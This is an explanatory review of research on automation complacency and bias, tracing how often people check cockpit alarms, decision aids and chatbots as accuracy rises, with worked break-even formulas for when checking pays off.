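# How accurate must a machine be before people stop checking it? The evidence from cockpit alarms to AI chatbots

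## What counts as checking, and what a threshold could mean

People who use an automated system, such as a cockpit alarm, a medical decision aid or a chatbot, can act on its output at once or check other evidence first. They tend to check less as the system's accuracy (the share of its outputs that are correct, which older studies call reliability) rises, and they then miss some of the remaining errors. Researchers have studied this since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later with alarms, decision aids and language models. A few laboratory studies come close to measuring an accuracy at which people stop checking, but the change they record is gradual, and no single figure holds across tasks.

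Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten factual questions, and it gets eight right and two wrong. The user looks up two of the answers, corrects the one that is wrong, and accepts the other eight, one of which is also wrong.

This user checked two of the ten answers. Checking means consulting evidence other than the system's answer before acting on it; many papers call it cross-checking or verification. The other eight are cases of blind acceptance, which means following the output without checking it. Agreement means ending with the same answer as the system, checked or not, and this user agreed with nine of the ten. Overreliance, in the narrow sense, means accepting an output that is wrong, which the user did with one of the two wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more widely, to include handing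 over decisions that a person should have kept. Neither sense covers the seven correct answers that the user accepted blindly.

A second user gets the same ten answers and looks up nine, skipping only the wrong answer that the first user missed. This user also corrects one error and misses one. Both users end up agreeing with the chatbot nine times out of ten, but the first checked 20 percent of the answers and the second checked 90 percent.

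Agreement also rises with accuracy even when people's checking habits stay the same. Someone who checks every output correctly will agree with the system exactly as often as it is right. If accuracy rises from 70 to 95 percent, so does agreement, which looks just like growing trust. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people respond to alarms, Schuler (2024) warns against interpreting agreement as trust when participants could see what was actually happening throughout.

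A person may also agree with the system because they already held the same view, so some researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice. They then count how often people change their answer to match the advice (the switch fraction) or measure how far they move towards it (the weight of advice). Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, these measures separate influence from coincidence. But a person who switches after looking the matter up scores the same as one who takes the chatbot's word for it.

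Agreement rates alone can mislead about which design makes people check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with ready-made chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and put source links and a search panel on the same page. One group saw individual words shaded by how uncertain the model was. They agreed with the chatbot more often than people who saw no uncertainty display (73 percent against 67) but showed no significant drop in checking. Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They agreed 67 percent of the time, the same as people who saw no display, but clicked a link on only 32 percent of questions, against 56 percent without the display.

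The definition has some borderline cases. The survey *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) lists asking the chatbot for a confidence rating among the steps people take to verify a response. That rating is not other evidence, because it comes from the system being checked. Reading the pages a chatbot cites does count, although the chatbot chose them. Asking a second chatbot probably counts too. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) records it as a form of verification alongside web search.

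### One system, several accuracies

A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a system may be far more trustworthy in one kind of output than in another. Alarms show this most simply. An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and a hazard is either there or not, which gives four outcomes. Schuler works through an example with 100 events:

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
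| Alarm sounds | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Alarm stays silent | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The system is right in the 32 hits and the 36 correct rejections, so its overall accuracy is 68 percent. But the people who work with it face either an alarm or silence, and the two are not equally reliable. Of the 56 alarms, 32 are genuine, so the chance that an alarm is right (its positive predictive value) is 32/56, or 57 percent. Of the 44 silences, 36 are justified, so the chance that silence is right (its negative predictive value) is 36/44, or 82 percent. A person could sensibly check every alarm and never check a silence, so asking whether they check "at 68 percent accuracy" has no good answer.

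Designers can change a machine's predictive values without changing its overall accuracy. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with two versions of a simulated mine detector. Both were right on 83 percent of trials, and half of all trials contained a mine. Per hundred trials, the first version gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the second gave 12 false alarms and 5 misses. These counts give a positive predictive value of 87 percent for the first version and 79 percent for the second, and negative predictive values of 80 and 88 percent.

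The rarity of the hazard matters even more. Schuler's system catches 80 percent of hazards and stays silent in 60 percent of safe cases. If 40 of 1,000 events were hazards instead of 400, it would produce 32 hits, 8 misses, 384 false alarms and 576 correct rejections. Overall accuracy would fall only to 61 percent, but the chance that an alarm is genuine would fall to 8 percent, while silence would be right almost 99 percent of the time. Laboratories usually make hazards much more common than they are in the world, so a threshold for overall accuracy measured there may not carry over to a real control room.

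A chatbot's output doesn't divide into alarms and silence, but its accuracy can similarly vary by topic. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten overall might be nearly perfect on capital cities and poor on case law.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, an older term in this literature, means watching or checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, identifies three features that most of them share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result.

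It is difficult to set a norm for how much people should check. An inspector who looks at one output in fifty may be negligent or may be using time well, depending on how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does, so a low rate of checking is not in itself complacency. Many researchers have avoided setting a norm and recorded only whether people missed a failure or noticed it too late. This measure does not distinguish people who never looked from people who looked but overlooked the failure.

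Automation bias means acting on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission), or failing to act because it gave none (an error of omission), when other evidence was available. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone who blindly followed the system in the table would make 24 errors of commission, one for each false alarm, and 8 of omission, one for each miss.

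The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and bias as different forms of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, in experts as well as beginners.

### Three different thresholds

"How accurate must a machine be before people stop checking it?" can get three different numbers in reply, and writers often mix them up.

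Benefit accuracy is the accuracy above which people with an aid do better than people without one. The much-quoted figure of 70 percent, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is a benefit accuracy. It is based on performance with and without an aid, and does not directly measure whether anyone checked.

Break-even accuracy is the accuracy above which the effort of a check outweighs the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a clerk uses software to read invoices. A check takes one minute and always catches an error, while an uncaught error takes twenty minutes to fix later. At 90 percent accuracy, a check saves two minutes of later work on average, so it is worth doing. At 95 percent, it saves one minute, the same time it takes. Above that, the clerk spends less time overall by not checking. The break-even point follows from these times, whether or not clerks actually stop checking there.

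Switching accuracy is the machine accuracy above which people are observed to accept output blindly more often than they check it. To find it, researchers have to watch clerks work at several levels of machine accuracy and count how often they check. If most clerks stop checking at 80 percent, they stop too early and are complacent between 80 and 95 percent. If they still check at 98 percent, they are wasting time.

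The three numbers can differ widely or coincide by chance. Schuler pooled earlier experiments and put the switch near 70 percent for alarms and 60 percent for silence, though only three publications had counted checks after alarms and only two after silence. The alarm figure happens to match the benefit accuracy from 2007. But an aid can be better than no aid and still be well worth checking, so the match doesn't show that people stop checking at the right moment.

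The accuracy at which people stop checking also describes a group, and may not match anyone in it. Yazan and colleagues found that some chatbot users fact-checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. If individuals stop checking abruptly but at very different levels of accuracy, the group's average rate of checking will still fall gradually, so a gradual curve is weak evidence that any one person changes gradually.

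### How researchers observe checking

Counting clicks is the most direct method. The experimenter hides the raw data behind a button or on a separate page, so that every check leaves a record. Even then, different measures can conflict. *Check the box!*, an experiment on automation bias in personnel selection, logged time, clicks and pages visited. At one level of the data, participants who had learned that the system made errors spent 121 seconds on average, against 234 in the control group, but clicked more often, 33 times against 28. They may have checked less, or just faster. Each group had only about 30 people, and results varied widely within groups, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

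Click records also miss whatever people can see without clicking, such as evidence in a second window on the same screen. Eye tracking can detect a glance at that window, since it records where the gaze rests and for how long. But it can't show whether the person took in the evidence and compared it with the system's answer.

With chatbots, the nearest equivalent is visiting a source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students' rates of hovering over and clicking on references were below 25 percent. The sample was very small, and the researchers acknowledge that mouse movements are an incomplete guide to attention. Yazan and colleagues installed a browser extension that recorded every address their 199 participants visited. This is a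 much better record, but it would not include a search on a phone, a question to a colleague or a fact recalled from school.

Asking people about their habits costs less than running laboratory studies and covers everyday use that those studies miss, but the answers are vague. In a survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 94.7 percent reported verifying responses some of the time, 3.9 percent said never and 1.4 percent said always. "Some of the time" could mean one answer in a hundred or ninety-nine, so we learn almost nothing from this about how often people check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interpretive study of users' own accounts, 11 percent said they do not verify at all, nearly three times the share in the American survey. Differences in the samples and questions may fully explain the gap. One participant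 in the 2025 study reported checking only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear, a habit that misses errors that sound right.

The remaining method is to plant errors and see who accepts them. This measures the outcome people ultimately care about, but it measures checking only indirectly. A participant may reject a planted error from memory without checking, and checking a correct answer has no effect the experimenter can see. Checking can also fail. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues described verifying carefully through web search and felt very confident, but got half the questions right.

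Planted errors also make a threshold hard to find. In the experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot was wrong half the time. This gave the researchers plenty of errors to study, but testing a single accuracy level can't show where checking would drop off as accuracy rose. At a more realistic accuracy of 98 percent, a participant would see only two errors in a hundred answers, far too few to learn much about that person's checking.

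## Cockpit simulations, 1993 to 2007: dependable systems are watched less

Automation took over much of the routine work of flying airliners in the 1970s and 1980s, and crews spent more of their time supervising equipment that rarely failed. Accidents suggested that they sometimes supervised it poorly. On December 29, 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 descended into the ground near Miami while its crew was busy with a landing-gear indicator light, and nobody noticed in time that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, had a code for complacency, defined as stemming from "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

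Jones and Endsley examined 143 of these incidents from 1986 to 1992, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the crew. Jones and Endsley counted such distraction separately from over-reliance on automation.

Incident reports can't show whether automation makes people watch less, because nobody files a report when a crew watches too little but nothing fails. Answering that question requires an experiment. An early one, using a simulated air traffic control task, looked for a loss of vigilance when people had computer help and found none.

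### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that did find a loss. Forty people each flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report for the US Navy, gives a fuller account of an experiment with the same design and 24 adults. This is very probably the first of the two experiments.

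The screen showed three tasks in separate windows. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. When a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge, an automated system normally turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the system missed the fault, and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key.

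Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) at the high level of accuracy and nine (56.25 percent) at the low level. For some participants, accuracy stayed the same throughout, high for half of them and low for the other half. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

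The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later block people with alternating accuracy caught significantly more of the failures. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant accuracy stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant-accuracy group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

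The more watchful group did about as well as everyone else on the joystick and fuel tasks and responded to faults no more slowly. So the people who missed failures could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting their other work.

### The level of accuracy or its steadiness

These experiments mainly compared constant accuracy with alternating accuracy, though they are a standard reference for the claim that people watch a machine less when it is more accurate. Alternating accuracy averaged about 72 percent over a session's high and low blocks. The constant group averaged about the same, since half its members had the high level and half the low.

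Within the constant group, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose automation caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions and those whose automation caught 56.25 percent. This surprised them somewhat, although it fit their theory. They had borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer the idea that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and become surer of it each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, people decide early how closely to watch a machine and have no reason to reconsider while its performance stays the same, even if that performance is poor.

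The evidence that the level of accuracy made no difference is weak, however, because the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. If the experimenters divided their 24 participants evenly, only about six people worked at each constant level, and those at the high level had just two failures to catch in each block. Another experiment that year found that people caught more failures when the automation was less accurate, though still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

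The two levels may also have looked more alike to participants than the percentages suggest. The percentages measured the share of malfunctions that the automation caught, and malfunctions took up only a small part of the time. In every ten minutes, the green light was wrong for at most 20 seconds at the high level and at most 70 seconds at the low level. Someone who glanced at a green light at a random moment in the "56 percent" condition would have found it correct almost nine times in ten.

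In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, so people only had to watch the gauges. They now caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's accuracy made no difference to how many they caught. This shows that people could see the faults when they had nothing else to attend to. It also fits the incident reports, in which crews who failed to monitor were most often busy with something else. The result makes it hard to set a threshold based on accuracy alone, because people watched equally accurate automation closely in one experiment and much less closely in the other.

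### Failures as rare as in real equipment

Automation that misses one fault in eight would be unacceptable in an airliner. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would remain a danger even when automation was between 99 and 100 percent accurate, but a system that accurate would have missed at most about two of the 192 malfunctions in their two-hour experiment, too few to test this.

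Researchers who want realistic accuracy therefore often stage a single failure and see how many people catch it. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) and found that people were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks or when it came late in a session. Because each person either catches the failure or misses it, such a test reveals little about any individual and can only measure what share of a group was paying enough attention at that moment.

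*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested conditions closer to those of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Here the level of accuracy did matter. As it rose, people trusted the system more and detected fewer failures, and at realistic levels their monitoring was severely impaired. They did worse on displays that took more thought to interpret. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that apparently covers the same two studies, ranks the monitoring task's complexity among the most important influences on performance.

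The contrast with the 1993 experiment has at least two possible explanations. Monitoring may hardly change between 56 and 87.5 percent accuracy and then get worse as the machine approaches perfection. Or it may get worse across the whole range, and the 1993 experiment was too small to detect the change. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the 1993 groups had about six people each.

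Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored the system less well the longer they used it, although people usually improve at a task with practice. Bailey found a continuing decline for highly accurate systems. If the decline continues outside the laboratory, a threshold measured in someone's first hour would probably be too high for that person a month later.

Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, were poorer monitors overall. These correlations are consistent with accuracy producing trust and trust producing neglect, but they don't show which came first. Someone who catches few failures sees fewer reasons to distrust the machine, so poor monitoring could also produce trust.

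### An aid that gives advice

In the gauge experiments, the automation could fail only by staying silent. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied an aid that could also give wrong instructions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always right. The other half had only the instruments.

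There were 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six. Skitka describes it as 94 percent accurate in its announcements and 94 percent accurate in its instructions, which makes 88 percent across all events. The average participant did as follows:

| | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
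| Missed events among the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed about 13 times as many of the unannounced events as people without it. They followed the wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one participant resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all of them.

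Over all 100 events in the monitoring task, people with the aid gave about five more correct responses than people without it, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong. In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues emphasize that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. The aid's accuracy was above the benefit accuracy for this task, yet people still overrelied on it. An employer who compared only total scores would favor the aid without seeing the new errors that came with it.

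Skitka remarks that people with the aid performed at almost exactly the aid's own level, 88.67 against 88. The scores were close because participants got about five of the aid's 88 correct events wrong but caught between five and six of its 12 errors, which roughly cancelled out. Had they simply copied the aid, they would have matched it on every event.

People without the aid were attentive, but less accurate than the 3 percent figure suggests. For the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 other events, a response had to be correct to count, and people without the aid managed that only about 82 percent of the time. The lenient rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

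Participants followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 81 or 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. If people checked according to how accurate they believed the aid to be, this group should have checked it often. Within the group, people who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, as one would expect. (Skitka interprets this as showing that people who found the aid *more* reliable made fewer errors, which doesn't fit the wording of the questions.) People who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

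Students flying a simulator for course credit have little reason to be careful, so it matters whether professionals behave the same way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could consult. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. The same pilots said afterwards that such a message would not be enough to diagnose a fire, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading about how they check.

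People don't use every automated aid, though. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could choose whether to let automation sort letters from numbers. Only 35 percent used it under normal conditions, and 50 percent did when the workload was high. When Riley repeated the test with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

Skitka also tested remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to each on-screen instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Participants told in training that they *must* verify the aid's instructions still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by those told only that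 they *could* verify them. Explaining the two typical errors and how to avoid them lowered the figure to 2.59, still more than two in five, but did not reduce missed events.

### Failing to look and failing to see

All of these experimenters recorded whether people responded to a failure, so we can't tell from the results how often anyone checked.

Take the gauges in the 1993 experiments. A fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. Suppose one participant glances at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognizes a fault when it is there. This person will catch about a third of the failures. Another participant glances every ten seconds but recognizes only one fault in three, perhaps because the pointers are always moving a little and a shifted one doesn't stand out. This person will also catch about a third, while looking three times as often. Only the first has cut back on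 checking. (The experimenters had set no standard for how often people should look.)

A student who pressed the wrong button at the aid's suggestion may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen a conflicting reading and followed the aid anyway. Skitka designed further studies to separate people who did not seek other information from people who saw it and discounted it. More checking would not have helped the second group.

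People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when searching is their only task and they have no automation to rely on. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener searches for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. They missed more because, after seeing many images without a tool, they gave up on each new image sooner.

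This matters because a more accurate machine leaves fewer failures to find. As accuracy rose, Bailey and Scerbo's participants may have looked at the displays less, or they may have looked as often but noticed fewer of the failures that occurred. Either would lower the detection rate. Rarity may also account for some of the gap in Skitka's experiment. The six unannounced events were identical for both groups, but people without the aid had to spot all 100 events themselves, roughly one every 40 seconds. People with the aid had to spot an event unprompted only about once every 11 minutes.

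The rarity of failures can't explain all the misses, however. People caught failures very efficiently at every level of accuracy when Parasuraman and colleagues gave them only the gauges to watch, so the misses in the three-task version came mainly from competition for attention. People probably looked at the gauges less often, although some may have looked at them while thinking about the fuel.

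An experimenter could separate the effect of accuracy from that of rare failures by holding the number of failures fixed. Automation that handles 16 malfunctions at 87.5 percent accuracy fails twice, as does automation that handles 200 at 99 percent. If people caught fewer of the two failures at 99 percent, rarity could not be the reason. But a gauge that malfunctioned 200 times in the same ten minutes would hardly resemble real equipment, and the constant red lights would draw people's eyes to it.

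## When is it rational to stop checking? The question raised in 2000

Experimenters in the 1990s often blamed missed failures on complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that you can't call someone complacent without knowing how often they should have checked. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures.

Imagine a guard with four screens who must look at each for at least five seconds at a time and notices any fault that shows on it during that time. The guard checks the screens in order for five seconds each, so each one is out of view for 15 seconds in every 20. The guard will therefore miss a quarter of the faults that show for ten seconds on one screen. If the screens matter equally, no other way of looking catches more, but a supervisor who knew only about the missed faults might still call the guard complacent.

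Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" was unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Investigators still use the word freely. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 percent of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined going back to 2005. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, warns that it is very difficult to define how often someone supervising a real system should ideally check it.

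Parasuraman and Manzey replied in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that researchers can set a workable standard without knowing the perfect rate of checking. They can compare people who use automation with people who do the same job by hand. Or they can choose a task in which a known set of readings is enough to confirm the machine's diagnosis, and count how many of those readings a person consults. This makes checking measurable, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki. A person who skips a reading has not fully verified the diagnosis, but may have been right to skip it if it took a long time to get and the machine was seldom wrong.

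In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best rate of checking. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they grew complacent. In this model, the best way to divide attention was the same at every level of accuracy, but that result depends on the task and the assigned penalties. For someone who receives answers one at a time and can check each of them, accuracy matters a great deal.

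### Deriving the break-even accuracy

Suppose a system's answers are right with probability p. Let c be the loss from checking an answer, which could be money, time or a worse result on some other task, and let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that a check catches every error and that correcting it adds no further loss.

A user who accepts an answer blindly loses L if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. The chance that it is wrong is 1 − p, so blind acceptance costs (1 − p)L on average. A check costs c every time. It is therefore worth making when

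(1 − p)L > c.

Dividing both sides by L gives 1 − p > c/L, or p < 1 − c/L, so the break-even accuracy is 1 − c/L. For the clerk with the invoices, c was one minute and L was twenty minutes, which gives a break-even accuracy of 95 percent.

The table gives the break-even accuracy for a check that costs 2 dollars. Its last column is for a check that catches only 60 percent of errors.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Check catches every error | Check catches 60% of errors |
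| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dollars | 80% | 66.7% |
| 100 dollars | 98% | 96.7% |
| 5,000 dollars | 99.96% | 99.93% |

If a system is right 97 percent of the time and an error costs 10 dollars, following it without checking loses an average of 30 cents per answer, which is less than the 2 dollars a check costs. If an error costs 5,000 dollars, the average loss is 150 dollars per answer, and checking is worth it. So there is no single accuracy at which people should stop checking.

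The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of c to L, so halving the cost of a check has the same effect as doubling the loss from an error. If a check costs 1 dollar instead of 2, the break-even accuracy for a 100-dollar error rises from 98 to 99 percent. This partly supports the complaint about poor design, because users have good reason to stop checking at a lower accuracy if a designer puts the evidence three menus deep.

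Checking nothing can be rational even when it means missing every error. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate, each check costs 2 dollars, and each uncaught error costs 100 dollars. Over 1,000 answers, checking everything would cost 2,000 dollars, while the ten expected errors would cost 1,000 dollars. A sensible user would therefore check nothing and miss all ten.

Users rarely know a system's exact accuracy, but to decide whether to check a single answer they need only an average. Someone who thinks a tool is equally likely to be 90 or 99.9 percent accurate should treat it as 94.95 percent accurate. If a mistake would cost 100 dollars and a check costs 2, that person should check the answer. Checking saves 8 dollars on average if the tool is 90 percent accurate and wastes 1.90 dollars if it is 99.9 percent accurate.

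It may be rational for people to check less gradually as accuracy rises, instead of stopping all at once at the break-even accuracy, because the effort of checking or the harm from an error may vary from one answer to the next.

### Checks that can fail

Now suppose that a check catches only a share d of errors. Checking then lowers the average loss due to errors from (1 − p)L to (1 − p)(1 − d)L, a reduction of (1 − p)dL. The check is worth making when this reduction exceeds its cost, c, so the break-even accuracy becomes 1 − c/(dL). With d = 0.6, c = 2 and L = 100, it is 1 − 2/60, or 96.7 percent.

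It is therefore rational to stop checking at a lower machine accuracy when the check is poor. Suppose a check costs 2 dollars and a missed error costs any user 100 dollars. At 97 percent accuracy, a user whose check catches every error should keep checking, while a user whose check catches only 60 percent of errors should stop. A check that catches 2 percent of errors or fewer is not worth 2 dollars at any accuracy.

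A check can also wrongly reject a correct answer, and this matters more as the machine becomes more accurate. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people who read online answers and accept, verify or discard each one. When these simulated people verify an answer, they judge it correctly 80 percent of the time. At that rate, a person who checked 100 answers, 95 of them right, would catch four of the five errors but throw out 19 good answers. This person would be better off not checking, unless a bad answer does far more harm than the loss of a good one.

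In many situations people can also do without the answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on stored information, includes a proof for this case. Suppose an answer is 95 percent likely to be right, a check costs 2 dollars and is correct 80 percent of the time, and doing without the answer costs 10 dollars. By the paper's formulas, the user should accept the answer without checking if an error would cost less than about 108 dollars, check it if an error would cost between 108 and 570 dollars, and do without it, also without checking, if an error would cost more.

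Checking stops being worthwhile at high stakes because an answer that passes the check still has a 1.3 percent chance of being wrong. If an error would cost more than 770 dollars, the user should not rely on the system even when the answer passes, so the check can't change the decision. A perfect check at the same price would be worth making whenever an error cost more than 50 dollars. Higher stakes therefore don't always call for more checking, and when the check is unreliable, they may be a reason not to use the system at all.

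### When to follow, ignore or check an alarm

An alarm can be wrong so often that it is sensible to ignore it. Schuler describes a rule by his adviser, Yang, that covers this case. The rule uses the alarm's positive predictive value (q here), which is the chance that an alarm is genuine.

When there is a hazard, a person is better off by A if they respond to the alarm than if they ignore it. When there is no hazard, they are better off by B if they ignore it. As before, checking reveals whether there is a hazard and subtracts c from their payoff.

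Someone who follows the alarm without checking loses B whenever it is false, an average loss of (1 − q)B. Checking is better if that loss exceeds c, which happens when q is below 1 − c/B. Someone who ignores the alarm loses A whenever it is genuine, an average loss of qA, so checking is better if q is above c/A. A person should therefore check when q is between c/A and 1 − c/B, follow the alarm when q is above that range, and ignore it when q is below.

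The upper bound is the earlier break-even accuracy with B in place of L. In Schuler's worked case, a correct response earns as many points as a wrong one loses, whether or not there is a hazard, and a check deducts half that many. If a correct response earns 10 points, then A and B are both 20 and c is 5, so the bounds are 5/20 and 1 − 5/20, or 0.25 and 0.75.

The two bounds can move separately. Suppose a missed hazard becomes much worse, so that A rises from 20 to 200. The lower bound falls to 2.5 percent, so an alarm is worth checking even if it is false 39 times in 40. The upper bound stays at 75 percent, because it depends on the loss from a false alarm.

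As more points are deducted for each check, the bounds move closer together. With A and B at 20, they meet at 0.5 when the deduction is 10 points. If the deduction is larger, checking is never the best choice, and the person should follow alarms that are more likely right than wrong and ignore the rest.

This happened in Schuler's experiment with 125 students. They used a joystick to keep a target in place, for up to 10 points a trial, while an automated aid told them whether a set of drone images contained a threat. They earned up to 5 points for a correct answer about the threat and lost nothing for a wrong one. Participants could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the joystick task to look at the images. On average, they earned 3.97 fewer joystick points in trials where they checked. That puts the lower bound at 3.97/5, or 0.794, and the upper bound at 0.206. No q can be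 both above 0.794 and below 0.206, so no alarm was worth checking, though participants checked many anyway.

The figure of 3.97 may be too high. The students chose when to check, and if weaker joystick players checked more often, part of the gap would reflect their skill. But no alarm would be worth checking unless the loss from checking fell below 2.5 points. The stakes also differ from those in most real work. A student who missed a threat lost the chance to earn 5 points, whereas missing one in a real surveillance mission could lead to deaths.

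### Uneven accuracy and what a check teaches

The simple formula treats every answer as equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that a chatbot gets 99.5 percent of easy questions right and 80 percent of hard ones, and that ten questions in every hundred are hard. Its overall accuracy is 97.55 percent, just below the 98 percent break-even point for a 2-dollar check and a 100-dollar error. A user who followed the formula would check all hundred answers, which would cost 200 dollars, slightly less than the 245 dollars in expected losses from checking none. A user who could tell the questions apart would spend 20 dollars checking only the hard ones and lose an expected 45 dollars to errors on the easy ones, for a total of 65 dollars.

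For this to work, there must be a way to tell which answers are doubtful. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies AI reasoning in which a fallible test that takes few resources scores each answer, and a reliable test is available but takes more. The paper proves that the best policy has two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the higher one, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the reliable test. This policy has the same form as Yang's rule, but it uses each answer's score instead of an average for the whole system.

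*The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, advises buyers to ask a vendor whether the system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, because those properties determine how much work review takes. The paper also compares the time needed to check an answer with the time needed to produce it. Copying fields out of a document takes much longer than confirming them, so software that does the copying can be worth buying even if someone reviews every field. In work that depends on judgement, checking a conclusion may take almost as long as reaching one. An AI system then saves little time unless people skip checks, and if the stakes don't allow that, they may as well do the work themselves.

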